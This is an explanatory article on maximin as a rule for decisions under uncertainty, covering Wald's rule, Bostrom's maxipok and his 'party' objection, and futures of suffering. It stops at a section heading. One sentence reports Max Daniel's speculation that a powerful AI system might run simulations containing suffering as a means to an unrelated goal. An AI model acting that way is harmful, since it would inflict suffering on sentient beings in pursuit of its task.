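# Maximin as a decision rule under existential risk

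## What are maximin, existential risk and maxipok?

Maximin is a rule for choosing between actions whose outcomes are uncertain. An agent who follows it finds the worst outcome each action could have and takes the action whose worst outcome is best. The mathematician Abraham Wald introduced the rule into statistics in the 1940s, and engineers and economists have used it ever since. In *Existential Risks*, a survey of the ways humanity might end, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) contrasted it with his own rule, maxipok, under which an agent maximises the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. He set maximin aside because, when humanity's survival is at stake, it implies that everyone should enjoy the present as if extinction were imminent.

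### Actions, states and outcomes

Decision theorists describe a choice by listing the actions open to the agent and the possible states of the world, which the agent does not control. Each combination of action and state leads to an outcome, and the payoff is a number that measures how good that outcome is. In the economist Charles Manski's (2026) account, *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, society's values determine the payoffs and researchers list the states.

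In one of his examples, a doctor can either monitor a patient at risk of some illness or treat the patient aggressively at once. Monitoring is better if the illness was never going to develop, because it spares the patient the side effects of treatment. Otherwise, treatment may be better. The doctor doesn't know whether the illness will develop, so she can't identify the best action and needs a reasonable way of choosing. Maximin is one of several candidates.

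One action dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Nearly all decision theorists agree that an agent should not take a dominated action. They disagree about how to choose when neither action dominates the other.

The list of states may be incomplete, because it includes only the possibilities that somebody has thought of and finds credible. This matters a great deal for a rule based on worst cases, since one additional terrible state can change which action ranks highest.

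### Wald's rule

Write u(a, s) for the payoff of action a in state s. An agent who follows maximin takes the action that solves

maxₐ minₛ u(a, s).

Read from the inside out, the formula first finds the lowest payoff of each action, which decision theorists call its security level, and then takes the action with the highest security level. Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, a tutorial on the rule, gives an example with three alternatives and five scenarios, where the payoffs are dollars:

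| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| x2 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| x3 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Maximin selects x1. The alternative x3 pays more in three of the five scenarios, but maximin rules it out because its payoff of $3 in s3 is one dollar less than x1's lowest payoff. Replacing the 9s in the table with nine million would not change the choice. The rule needs only the order of the payoffs from worst to best, not their sizes or any probabilities.

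Another version of the rule applies to requirements rather than payoffs. An action is admissible only if it satisfies some condition, such as a bridge bearing a given load, in every state on the list. Sniedovich observes that if every action fails in at least one state, the problem has no solution.

Wald came to the rule through problems of sampling. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, describes an inspector who must accept or reject a batch of manufactured goods when the proportion of defective units is unknown. Checking every unit would cost too much, so the inspector has to decide from a sample. The state here is the unknown probability distribution from which the data come. Wald judged a method of deciding by its average loss in each state, which he called its risk, and looked for the method whose greatest risk was smallest. He had already put the rule in this form in the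 title of a 1945 paper, *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*. Statisticians call the same rule "minimax" when the numbers are losses and "maximin" when they are gains. Wald did use probabilities for the samples an inspector might draw in a given state, but not for the states themselves.

The 1950 book also contains the picture that most people now associate with the rule. Wald showed that a statistical decision problem can be treated as a two-player zero-sum game, the sort that John von Neumann had analysed, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. In the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Statistical game*, the players are nature and the statistician. In an article also titled *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald used theorems about such games to prove that minimax solutions exist under rather weak conditions. Opinions differ on how far this side of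 his work depended on von Neumann's 1928 paper, according to the University of St Andrews account of Wald's career.

The game explains why someone would look only at the worst case. Suppose a hostile opponent will see which action the agent takes and then choose the state. The agent can expect the lowest payoff in whichever row they choose, so it makes sense to choose the row whose lowest payoff is highest. The opponent is imaginary and represents a situation in which, as Sniedovich puts it, "we simply have no clue" which states are likelier than others. Much of the debate about maximin is over whether this ignorance is enough like facing a hostile opponent.

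### Ties, probabilities and the lack of them

Maximin often leaves ties. Sniedovich's tutorial opens with a slightly different table, in which the payoff of x3 in scenario s3 is 4 rather than 3. Then x1 and x3 both have a security level of 4, and maximin ranks them equally. Leximin breaks this tie by comparing the worst outcomes first, then the second worst if those are equal, and so on until a difference appears. In ascending order, the payoffs of x1 are 4, 4, 5, 6, 9 and those of x3 are 4, 5, 7, 8, 8, so leximin ranks x3 higher because its second-worst payoff is 5 rather than 4. Leximin compares payoffs of the same rank even when they occur in different scenarios, as the second-worst payoffs of x1 and x3 do. Leximin also has the advantage that, with a finite list of states, it never selects a dominated action, whereas maximin may rank such an action equal to the one that dominates it.

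The usual rival to both is expected utility. Here the agent gives each state a probability, multiplies each payoff by the probability of its state, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σₛ p(s) u(a, s).

If each scenario in the table above has a probability of one fifth, the expected payoff is 5.6 for x1, 5.4 for x2 and 6.2 for x3, so x3 is best. If s3 instead has a probability of nine tenths and the other four scenarios share the rest equally, x2 is best. Maximising expected payoff requires more information than maximin does, because the agent must supply probabilities as well as payoffs that measure how much better one outcome is than another. Changing either can change which option is best.

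Minimax regret, like maximin, does not use probabilities for the states. The regret of an action in a state is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state, and the agent takes the action whose largest regret is smallest. In the table, the largest regrets are 5 for x1, 7 for x2 and 4 for x3, so the rule selects x3, although it has the worse security level. As Manski remarks, people sometimes confuse this rule with maximin, but the two agree only in special cases.

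These rules matter most under deep uncertainty, also called Knightian uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown or the parties cannot agree on them. Manski uses Daniel Ellsberg's term "ambiguity" for a closely related situation, in which an agent can list the possible states but puts no probability distribution on them. He gives the example of climate modelling, where several dozen groups around the world run models and researchers have found no agreed way to rank them. A planner could treat each model as a possible state but would have no sound basis for weighting them.

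### Existential risk

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for desirable development. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. The paper classifies risks by how many people and generations they affect and how badly they affect them. Existential risks rank at or near the top on both measures, because the harm is crushing and extends over all or almost all future generations. A world war or a dark age would not be an existential catastrophe if humanity could eventually recover.

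Bostrom's 2013 paper distinguishes four classes of existential risk, defined in terms of technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest attainable. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity, perhaps because civilisation collapses for good. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in a way that irreversibly wastes most of the possible value. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but then permanently loses them. (Bostrom's 2002 paper has an earlier division into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, with slightly different boundaries.) By "humanity" Bostrom means intelligent life descended from Earth, so a species that had changed beyond recognition could still count.

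Two details of Bostrom's definition will complicate any rule that ranks outcomes from worst to best. The definition does not require an existential catastrophe to be bad all things considered, and he allows that one could be a blessing if it prevented a worse one. He also notes that, on some theories of value, some states are much worse than death or nonexistence. His chart could have a further column for these, labelled "hellish severity", but he does not explore it. Existential catastrophes may therefore differ enormously in how bad they are.

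Nobody can say with much precision how likely such a catastrophe is. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom describes estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for this century as fairly typical among people who have examined the question, though they depend heavily on subjective judgment. An informal poll, mainly of academic experts, gave a median of 19 per cent for human extinction by 2100. The Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, used 0.1 per cent a year when setting its discount rate, or about 9.5 per cent over a century. In 2002 Bostrom thought it misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, but he gave no time frame. These estimates do not all refer to the same event, and an informal poll is weak evidence. Still, they show why a rule that needs no probabilities might appeal to people who worry about extinction.

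Bostrom does not draw that conclusion. He takes probability here to mean something like the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would have given the available evidence. On that reading, we have no reason to leave out a probability just because it is hard to measure.

### Maxipok

The name maxipok comes from the instruction to "maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome'". An OK outcome is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In symbols, the agent takes the action that solves

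maxₐ P(OK | a),

where P(OK | a) is the probability of an OK outcome if the agent takes action a.

Bostrom adopts the rule because an existential catastrophe would destroy so much value. He assumes, for simplicity, that lives usually have positive value, that the values of separate lives add up, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it is lived or whether the person already exists. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length are possible. Lowering the probability of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. Including space colonisation would raise the figure by many orders of magnitude. If the assumptions hold, a person acting from impersonal concern for humankind will seldom find anything else as valuable as reducing existential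 risk.

Maxipok rests on a calculation of expected utility and is a simplified version of one. An agent who gave every OK outcome a payoff of 1 and every existential catastrophe a payoff of 0, and then maximised expected utility, would always make the same choices as a follower of maxipok. The rule therefore treats a tolerable future the same as a magnificent one if neither is a catastrophe, and extinction next year the same as extinction in ten thousand years if both come before technological maturity. Bostrom calls it "a kind of satisficing rule", meaning one under which an outcome only has to be good enough. He offers it as a rule of thumb to help altruists set priorities, and he grants that there are other moral ends.

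Applying maxipok requires probabilities, or at least a judgment about which action makes an OK outcome more likely, and a way to tell OK outcomes from the rest. Maximin can be applied without probabilities, but it requires a ranking of the worst outcomes, including those that are not OK in Bostrom's sense.

### Rawls's maximin

Readers who know "maximin" from political philosophy probably have a different principle in mind. John Rawls held in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that, within certain constraints, a society should arrange its institutions so that the worst-off group does as well as possible. Bostrom notes in both papers that economists also call this principle "maximin", and that his objection does not necessarily affect it.

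Wald's rule and Rawls's principle use much the same formula, but Wald's takes the minimum over states of the world, only one of which is real, while Rawls's takes it over groups of people, all of whom are real. A government that knew exactly what each tax system would do to everyone would have no use for Wald's rule, since it would face no uncertainty, but it could still ask which system is best for the poorest. Mathematicians used the formula long before either man, sometimes for problems that involved no uncertainty. In 1857 James Joseph Sylvester asked for the smallest circle that encloses a given set of points, which amounts to choosing a centre so that the farthest point is as near as possible.

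Rawls is partly responsible for the confusion. He imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place they would occupy in it, and argued that they would use the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty and so choose a principle that protects the worst off. Someone could reject the rule of choice but accept the principle of justice on other grounds, which is presumably why Bostrom wrote "not necessarily". From here on, "maximin" means the rule of choice.

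### Three actions and four states

The following hypothetical example uses these definitions together. A generation can consume its spare resources now (A), spend them on reducing the risk of extinction (B), or spend them on making a possible future of suffering less severe (C). It does not know which of four possible states the world is in.

| Action | S1: unpreventable doom, with some time left | S2: a preventable extinction threat | S3: a future of suffering | S4: a secure future |
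|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: consume now | 2 | 2 | −1000 | 1000 |
| B: reduce extinction risk | 1 | 1000 | −1000 | 1000 |
| C: make a future of suffering less severe | 1 | 1 | −400 | 1000 |

Unpreventable doom is an extinction that no available action makes less likely. In S1 the generation will perish whatever it does, and consuming brings it slightly more enjoyment in the time left (2 rather than 1). In S2 a threat is coming that B would avert, so B leads to a long and good future, while A and C bring only small enjoyments before extinction. In S3 humanity survives into a future dominated by suffering. Work against extinction does not improve that future, and C makes the suffering less severe but does not make the future good. In S4 all goes well under every action.

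A payoff of zero represents a world that ends at once, with nothing good or bad after it, so negative payoffs represent futures worse than extinction. The table contains no probabilities, and all its payoffs are illustrative. Bostrom's estimates imply a far larger gap than the one between 2 and 1000, and nobody has measured a value for S3. The payoffs in S3 and S4 also leave out the extra unit of enjoyment from consumption, which is negligible beside figures that large. By Bostrom's definition, the outcomes worth 1000 are OK outcomes and all the others are existential catastrophes, including the −400 that C yields in S3.

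## What is Bostrom's argument that maximin tells us to party?

Bostrom objected to maximin, in a few sentences and half in jest, on the grounds that it implies we should party. Something that nobody can prevent might wipe out humanity at any moment. An agent who considers only worst cases will plan for that, and the best plan is to enjoy whatever time is left. Bostrom never stated his premises, but most of the argument holds up once they are spelled out. His example is the weak part, because the extinction it describes might happen too fast for anyone to party first.

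### The two passages

Bostrom discussed maximin at the end of his 2002 paper, just after defining maxipok. He wrote that we cannot completely eliminate existential risks, because a vacuum phase transition that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago could reach us at any moment. (A vacuum phase transition, or vacuum decay, is a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a state of lower energy, which would destroy everything in its path.) Under maximin, we should therefore choose the act with the greatest benefits on the assumption that extinction is imminent, so we should all start "partying as if there were no tomorrow". Bostrom granted that this option is attractive, but replied that there might be a tomorrow, especially if we act wisely.

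The 2013 paper repeats the example and the conclusion in a drier tone. Bostrom now calls maximin "popular" and no longer describes maxipok as a satisficing rule. He also narrows maxipok from a rule of thumb for moral action in general, as it was in 2002, to one for action out of impersonal concern for humankind. He replaces the joke about tomorrow with a remark that the party implication is "perhaps tempting" but "implausible", without giving reasons. The joke had contained his only reasons for rejecting the implication, namely that extinction may not be imminent and that people's choices affect whether it is.

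In both versions he limited the claim to "the present context". He did not say that maximin is a bad rule for accepting batches of goods or designing bridges.

### The argument in premises

Neither paper sets the argument out step by step. The following reconstruction is not Bostrom's, though it stays close to his wording:

1. Whatever humanity does, it may go extinct soon.
2. No possible outcome is worse than going extinct soon.
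3. Maximin ranks actions by their worst outcomes and by nothing else.
4. So under maximin the only benefits that count are those that people enjoy before such an extinction.
5. Consuming now yields more of these benefits than any other action.
6. So maximin tells humanity to consume now.

The worst case in Bostrom's argument has to be extinction soon, which would cut off nearly everything of value that might have followed. Humanity will inevitably go extinct at some point, if only because of the heat death of the universe, as Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. If humanity lasted as long as thermodynamics allows, its extinction would not be a catastrophe in any sense that bears on decisions.

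The earlier table of three actions and four states illustrates the argument. Bostrom's passage does not consider outcomes worse than extinction, so we leave out S3, the future of suffering. The remaining states are unpreventable doom (S1), a preventable threat (S2) and a secure future (S4). Across these states, the lowest payoff is 2 for consuming now (A), 1 for reducing extinction risk (B) and 1 for making a future of suffering less severe (C), so maximin selects A.

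B loses by a single unit, in a state where nothing could have saved anyone. Its advantage of 998 units in S2 plays no part. Since every action does as badly in S1 as it does anywhere, the formula for maximin shrinks to

maxₐ minₛ u(a, s) = maxₐ u(a, S1).

An agent who was certain of S1 would solve exactly the same problem. Bostrom's phrase about choosing on the assumption of imminent extinction is therefore literally accurate, although a follower of maximin need not believe that the world is about to end.

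Without S1, the result reverses. If S2 and S4 were the only possible states, B's lowest payoff would be 1000 and A's would still be 2, so maximin would favour reducing extinction risk. The argument therefore requires a possible extinction that humanity could do nothing to prevent, not just any possible extinction.

Vacuum decay in a distant galaxy is a clear example of this because nobody could claim to have a safeguard against it, but less exotic examples would also work. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom thought that with enough warning we would have a good chance of diverting an asteroid with a rocket carrying a nuclear bomb. The rocket could still miss, and in that state the people who paid for it would die having enjoyed slightly less than they would have without it, just as in S1. There is such a state for every safeguard that costs something and might fail, so maximin would recommend the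 party even if physicists proved that the vacuum is stable.

### Why lowering the probability earns nothing

Maximin ranks doing nothing above a programme that would cut the chance of extinction this century from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, even though most people would think such a programme one of the best things anyone had ever done. Extinction would still be possible, so the worst outcome of running the programme is extinction plus the programme's costs, which is worse than extinction alone. The ranking would be the same if the programme cut the chance to one in a billion.

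An action can rank higher under maximin only by removing the worst case, which means bringing its probability to zero, or by making it less bad. Suppose that a fourth action, in which the generation spends its spare resources on comforts for people's last days, yields 3 in S1 and S2 and the usual 1000 in S4. Maximin would rank it above every other action in the table. The rule thus has the odd result that a slightly more comfortable end counts for more than any improvement in the odds of avoiding the end, so long as some risk remains.

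Expected utility shows how much this throws away. Restore the extra unit of enjoyment that the table left out as negligible, so that A pays 1001 in S4, and write p for the probability of S2. Choosing B over A then costs one unit if either S1 or S4 is the true state and gains 998 units if S2 is:

EU(B) − EU(A) = 998p − (1 − p) = 999p − 1.

So B has the higher expected utility whenever p is above 1/999, or about 0.1 per cent. An agent who assigns a probability of 1 in 500 to a preventable threat and the rest to unpreventable doom is extremely pessimistic, but B is still the better choice, with an expected utility of about 3 against 2 for A. Maximin would select A even if the probabilities were reversed and the preventable threat was almost certain.

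Raising the stakes doesn't help either, because replacing the 1000 with Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ possible lives leaves the lowest payoffs unchanged.

Under maxipok, unpreventable doom (S1) does not affect the choice, because no action leads to an OK outcome there. The probability of an OK outcome is the probability of S4 if the generation chooses A or C, and the combined probability of S2 and S4 if it chooses B. A follower of maxipok will therefore choose B if S2 has any probability. Bostrom presumably thought the comparison worth making because S1 determines the choice under maximin.

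Maximin also rules out a compromise. Suppose the generation can divide its spare resources, so that consuming a share x of them yields 1 + x in S1. The lowest payoff is highest when x equals 1, so the generation should spend nothing on reducing extinction risk, however little a measure would require. The only exception is resources that would have added nothing to anyone's enjoyment if consumed.

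### Could anyone rule out unpreventable doom?

Physicists disagree about whether anything like Bostrom's vacuum phase transition can happen. Showing that it can't might offer a way out of his argument. A straightforward extrapolation of the Standard Model, the current theory of particles and forces, implies that our vacuum is only metastable, like a ball resting in a hollow on a hillside that would roll further down if something pushed it over the edge. If a small region of space fell into the lower-energy state, it would release enough energy to drag its surroundings down too, and a bubble would spread outwards at close to the speed of light. Ordinary chemistry could not exist inside the bubble.

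*Vacuum Decay*, a survey of 20 physicists, found a mean credence of 46 per cent that our vacuum is metastable. The survey is better evidence that physicists disagree than of how likely metastability is. Seven respondents answered between 0 and 10 per cent, seven between 70 and 95 per cent, and six answered 50 per cent. Three of those six explained that they could make no definite prediction. Only 19 per cent of the physicists who received the survey replied.

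Even if the vacuum is metastable, decay is a remote danger. According to *Vacuum Decay*, it would happen by chance so rarely that it has not occurred anywhere in the observable universe since the big bang, and even the largest supernovae are far too weak to trigger it. Advanced technology might be able to trigger it. Assuming metastability, the respondents gave a mean credence of 19 per cent that some arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably cause decay, though 11 of the 20 put it at zero. Decay in Bostrom's remote galaxy would therefore require either a very unlikely chance event or inhabitants with extremely advanced technology.

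None of this saves maximin, because the rule gives a very improbable state as much weight as a likely one. Bostrom also holds that a risk exists whenever the available evidence leaves some probability of harm, even if we later learn that the harm was never possible. His example is the worry, at the time of the first atomic bomb, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk in 1945.

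He also argued in the 2013 paper that an analysis which finds a tiny probability of disaster may contain a hidden mistake, and that the chance of such a mistake can easily be greater than the calculated probability. Most of the remaining risk may then come from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. So a physicist who calculated that the vacuum will never decay would have good reason to be reassured, but could not honestly remove vacuum decay from the list of possible states. The same is true of dangers that nobody has yet imagined, which have a separate entry in Bostrom's 2002 list of extinction risks. More knowledge can make unpreventable doom look less likely, but it cannot reduce the probability to zero, and under maximin any possibility with a probability above zero still counts in full.

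An agent could instead ignore any worst case that is too unrealistic. That adds a plausibility threshold to the rule, which the agent would then have to specify.

### When doom leaves no time

The claim that consuming now gives the most benefit before extinction depends on how long people have left. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom suggested that stronger measures against epidemics would probably be worth their cost even apart from existential risk, since they would also protect people from ordinary disease. If unpreventable extinction were fifty years away, people would benefit from such measures in the meantime, so maximin might well favour them, and it might favour schools and roads too.

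But doom next year is worse than doom in fifty years, because people get less out of life first, and doom next week is worse still. An agent following maximin therefore plans for the earliest date under consideration, and by then few investments will have paid off. This is why Bostrom concludes that maximin favors a party over half a century of good public health. A bubble moving at nearly the speed of light would also give little or no warning, so people could not wait until they saw it coming to celebrate.

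Extending this reasoning slightly also removes the recommendation to party. Bostrom's bubble could arrive at any moment, including now, before anyone has consumed or prevented anything. In this state, S0 (instant doom), every action has a payoff of 0. Bostrom does not discuss this case, and the working that follows is not his. The table lists each action's payoffs from worst to best, again leaving out the future of suffering.

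| States on the list | A: consume now | B: reduce extinction risk | C: make a future of suffering less severe | Maximin selects | Leximin selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, S2, S4 | 2, 2, 1000 | 1, 1000, 1000 | 1, 1, 1000 | A | A |
| S2, S4 | 2, 1000 | 1000, 1000 | 1, 1000 | B | B |
| S0, S2, S4 | 0, 2, 1000 | 0, 1000, 1000 | 0, 1, 1000 | no preference | B |
| S0, S1, S2, S4 | 0, 2, 2, 1000 | 0, 1, 1000, 1000 | 0, 1, 1, 1000 | no preference | A |

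If instant doom is the only kind that can't be prevented, every action has a lowest payoff of 0, and maximin ranks them equally. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing second-worst payoffs, which are 1000 for B, 2 for A and 1 for C, so it selects B and the argument for partying fails.

If we add a slower unpreventable doom, leximin chooses A again. With both S0 and S1 on the list, the second-worst outcome is 2 for A and 1 for each of the other actions. When every action has the same payoff in some state, leximin ranks the actions as if that state were not there. Instant doom therefore makes no difference to leximin, and the choice depends on the other states. A bubble that could arrive at this instant could equally arrive next month, so an agent who takes Bostrom's example seriously has to include both.

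Bostrom's conclusion is slightly too strong as a claim about maximin proper, because once instant doom is possible, the rule permits the party but doesn't require it. Leximin does require it, at least when the list of states is finite. If doom could come at any point in continuous time, there is no second-earliest moment and so no second-worst outcome to compare. An extended definition of leximin could deal with this, and it might well favour A, which gives a better outcome than B at every later date on which unpreventable doom could strike.

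The correction does little to help the case for maximin. A rule that ranks all the actions equally gives humanity no reason to protect itself. An action that painlessly ended the world at once would have a payoff of 0 in every state, so its lowest payoff would match all the others, and maximin would rank it equal to them, while leximin would rank it last.

### What Bostrom's conclusion is supposed to prove

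The argument is a *reductio ad absurdum*, which shows that a claim is wrong by deriving something unacceptable from it. If maximin were the right rule for choices about human survival, humanity should stop protecting itself and party. Humanity should not do this, so maximin is the wrong rule for those choices. Bostrom barely defends the premise that humanity should not do this, because he expects his readers to agree with it, and nearly all of them will.

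Someone who accepts the conclusion that we should party would have to hold that a tiny extra pleasure in a doomed world justifies giving up a long and good future in a world that could have been saved. They would have to hold this even if physicists cut their estimate of the danger by a factor of a billion, because maximin ignores how likely each outcome is. The reasoning would also be hard to confine to human survival. Any of us might die tonight from a burst blood vessel, whatever precautions we take, and a person who dies tonight gets nothing from a pension or a half-finished degree. Anyone who accepts maximin's case for partying would need to explain why the same reasoning doesn't tell them to stop paying into a pension.

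A more careful defender might restrict maximin to agents who have no idea how likely the states are. That position is respectable, but it fits this case badly because people do have some idea. Physicists may not know whether the vacuum can decay, but they have good reason to think that such an event is extremely rare, and an agent who treats it the same as every other danger ignores that knowledge. The position would be stronger for two threats about which people were equally ignorant.

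Even if the reductio succeeds, it does not establish maxipok, because other rules also avoid the party. In the example, maximising expected utility leads to B unless the preventable threat is vanishingly unlikely. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* also rejects maxipok, arguing that many other interventions rival existential risk reduction in expected value, even under strong longtermism (roughly, the view that effects on the far future matter most). That criticism does not affect Bostrom's case against maximin.

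Those who want to keep some form of worst-case reasoning have to deny one of the premises, but they disagree about which one. Supporters of a plausibility threshold exclude remote possibilities like vacuum decay, so they deny that humanity may, in the relevant sense, go extinct soon whatever it does. Supporters of maxmin expected utility change the rule. Instead of comparing the single worst outcome of each action, as maximin does, they compare each action's lowest expected utility across a range of probability estimates, so making extinction less likely can count in an action's favour. Critics who reject maximin altogether can accept every premise, since they agree with Bostrom that the conclusion discredits the rule.

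The remaining premise, which Bostrom does not state in either passage, is that nothing is worse than going extinct soon. He starts from existential risks, which include permanent stagnation and badly flawed futures, and ends with the assumption of imminent extinction. That step follows only if extinction is the worst of these outcomes. His simplifying assumption that lives usually have positive value gives some support to this premise, since a stagnant civilisation that lasted a million years would then be much better than none.

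The word "usually" allows for exceptions, which Bostrom recognized. His 2002 paper mentions Silenus, who in Greek myth told King Midas that it was better not to exist, and Arthur Schopenhauer, who argued for much the same view. Bostrom wrote that if they were right, a humanity that chose to die out would not have suffered an existential disaster. He therefore says that his definition of sudden extinction risks implicitly assumes that being alive is not worse than the alternative. The party argument depends on a similar assumption about every future humanity might have. If even one possible future is worse than extinction, a follower of maximin has to plan for something other than extinction.

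## What if the worst case is a future of suffering?

Bostrom's premise that nothing is worse than going extinct soon is false if some possible future contains enough suffering. In the earlier table of three actions and four states, adding such a future changes maximin's choice from consuming now to making the suffering less severe. But if the measures against suffering might fail, maximin selects consuming now again, and if someone had a certain and painless way of ending humanity, maximin would select that.

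In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for discussing how to do the most good, the user MichaelStJules suggested on 6 September 2020 that maximin, or a policy of minimising the risk of very horrible outcomes, might lead people to concentrate on preventing badly "net negative" futures, in which the bad outweighs the good. He noted that this was contrary to Bostrom's claim about partying. He was replying to *How to think about an uncertain future* (2020), a post by the user weeatquince about planning under deep uncertainty. The comment is short and doesn't work through an example.

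The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works mainly on preventing futures of suffering, makes the underlying point more fully in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. It objects that Bostrom's definition of existential risk lumps together events that lead to vast suffering and events that lead to extinction. It argues that many value systems would not rank extinction as the worst possible outcome.

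### Hellish severity and s-risks

Bostrom's 2013 paper grades the severity of a risk as imperceptible, endurable or crushing, and counts death as crushing. In a note, Bostrom mentions a further grade, "hellish severity", which would cover states worse than death, such as horrible incurable diseases, but he sets it aside. He doesn't return to it in his passage on maximin two subsections later, although an outcome of hellish severity would falsify the premise that extinction is the worst case.

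The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), the text of a talk by Max Daniel, defines an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. It classes s-risks as the existential risks with the largest scope and greatest severity. Extinction would remove everything of value from humanity's future. An s-risk outcome would also add a great deal that people want to avoid whatever their other values, and could affect sentient life throughout the universe.

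The centre qualified this classification in June 2019. Suppose that suffering fills a quarter of the universe and happiness fills the rest. This is suffering on a cosmic scale, but someone who thinks the happiness outweighs it might regard such a future as the fulfilment of humanity's potential, and therefore not as an existential catastrophe. For maximin, it matters whether a future is worse than extinction, and not every s-risk leads to a future that everyone would rank below extinction. State S3 in the table does represent such a future, since its payoffs are all negative.

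Daniel argued that such a future could come about without anyone wanting it. People might create artificial beings that can suffer but can't tell anyone. A powerful AI system might run simulations that contain suffering as a means to some unrelated goal, or rival groups might cause huge suffering while fighting over resources. He compared these possibilities to factory farming and most wars, which cause severe suffering although few of the people involved seek it. He therefore judged s-risks not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. He gave no figures, and the comparison depends on one's estimate of the AI risk. His argument does make S3 more than a logical possibility, which would matter to anyone who adds a plausibility threshold to maximin.

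### What maximin selects in the full table

Each action does worst in S3. The lowest payoff is −1000 for consuming now (A), −1000 for reducing extinction risk (B) and −400 for making a future of suffering less severe (C). Maximin therefore selects C, and so does leximin, because no other action ties with it. The worst case is now S3 rather than unpreventable doom, so the extra unit of enjoyment that led maximin to select the party no longer matters. MichaelStJules was right that Bostrom's conclusion doesn't follow if the list of states includes a future worse than extinction that some action would improve.

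C is not obviously a sensible choice, however. An agent who chooses it gives up the chance to save humanity in S2, where a preventable threat is on its way. B and C have the same payoffs in S1 and S4, so the difference between their expected utilities depends only on p₂ and p₃, the probabilities of S2 and S3:

EU(C) − EU(B) = 600p₃ − 999p₂.

C has a higher expected utility than B only if a future of suffering is more than about 1.7 times as likely as a preventable extinction threat. If the probability of the threat is 20 per cent and that of a future of suffering is 1 per cent, B is better by about 194 units, but maximin still selects C. Once we include the unit of enjoyment that the table leaves out, C has a higher expected utility than A, the party, whenever p₃ is above 1/600. People who maximise expected utility and people who follow maximin can thus agree that humanity should not party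 but disagree about what it should do instead.

The table separates work against extinction from work on the quality of the future, as many writers do. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill treat preventing extinction and choosing among futures in which humanity survives as different ways to affect the far future. Daniel's example of work that helps only against extinction is building disaster shelters, which might save humanity but would do little to change what happens to the survivors.

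But saving humanity could also make a future of suffering possible. In the table, all goes well once B averts the threat in S2. Suppose there is another state, S2*, in which B averts the threat and humanity goes on to a future worth −1000, while under A and C it dies out, with payoffs of 2 and 1. Suppose also that a future of suffering could arise only in this way, so we can remove S3. The lowest payoff is then 2 for A, −1000 for B and 1 for C. Maximin again selects the party, but protecting humanity, which previously lost by one unit, now ranks far below both alternatives.

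Some people have such worries without accepting maximin. In the same discussion, on 15 September 2020, MichaelStJules wrote that human extinction could be good if it prevented suffering from spreading through space. He therefore didn't regard reducing extinction risk as robustly good, though he didn't call it robustly bad either. The essay *The Future Might Not Be So Great* says that the case for prioritizing extinction risk assumes that humanity's survival has a highly positive expected value. One can dispute that assumption by arguing that bad futures are likely or that good ones are less good than people hope.

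### Improving the worst case or making it less likely

MichaelStJules mentioned two policies together: maximising the value of the worst outcome, and minimising the risk of very horrible outcomes. Only the policy of maximising the value of the worst outcome is maximin. Minimising the risk of horrible outcomes means choosing a line t, below which an outcome counts as horrible, and then taking the action that solves

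minₐ P(u(a, s) < t).

This rule requires probabilities, and it can favour a different action from maximin. Daniel suggested that stronger international cooperation might reduce s-risks by making conflicts less likely. Call this action E, and divide S3 into two states. In S3a, cooperation prevents the future of suffering and leads to a good one, worth 1000. In S3b, it fails, and the payoff is −1000. C yields −400 in both states. Maximin selects C because its lowest payoff is higher than E's, even if S3a is 99 times as likely as S3b.

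If t is −100, minimising the risk of a horrible outcome favours E. Cooperation would prevent 99 per cent of the risk, while C would prevent none, because −400 is still below the line. If t is −500, C is better than E because it lifts the future of suffering above the line in both states. An advocate of this policy therefore has to say where the line is and why. Someone who cares about how bad outcomes are as well as how likely they are could avoid the problem by using expected utility.

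MichaelStJules added a proviso that people should expect to do more good than bad, which goes beyond maximin because it requires a judgment about what is likely. Daniel went further, arguing that the scope and severity of a risk are not enough to make it a priority, because it also matters how likely the risk is, how easily people can reduce it and how many are already working on it. He therefore rejected the simple argument that preventing s-risks is the best thing to do because they are the worst risks. That argument assumes that the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks, which he considered false on nearly any view of what is valuable.

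Daniel also denied that the case for preventing s-risks resembles Pascal's wager. In the version he described, hell is so bad that people should do whatever it takes to avoid it, however unlikely they think it is. He wanted to weigh the evidence and arrive at a probability distribution over possible futures. He didn't mention maximin, but his objection to the simple argument applies to it. The suffering reply shows what follows from accepting maximin, but people worried about s-risks don't need to accept it.

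### When no remedy is certain to work

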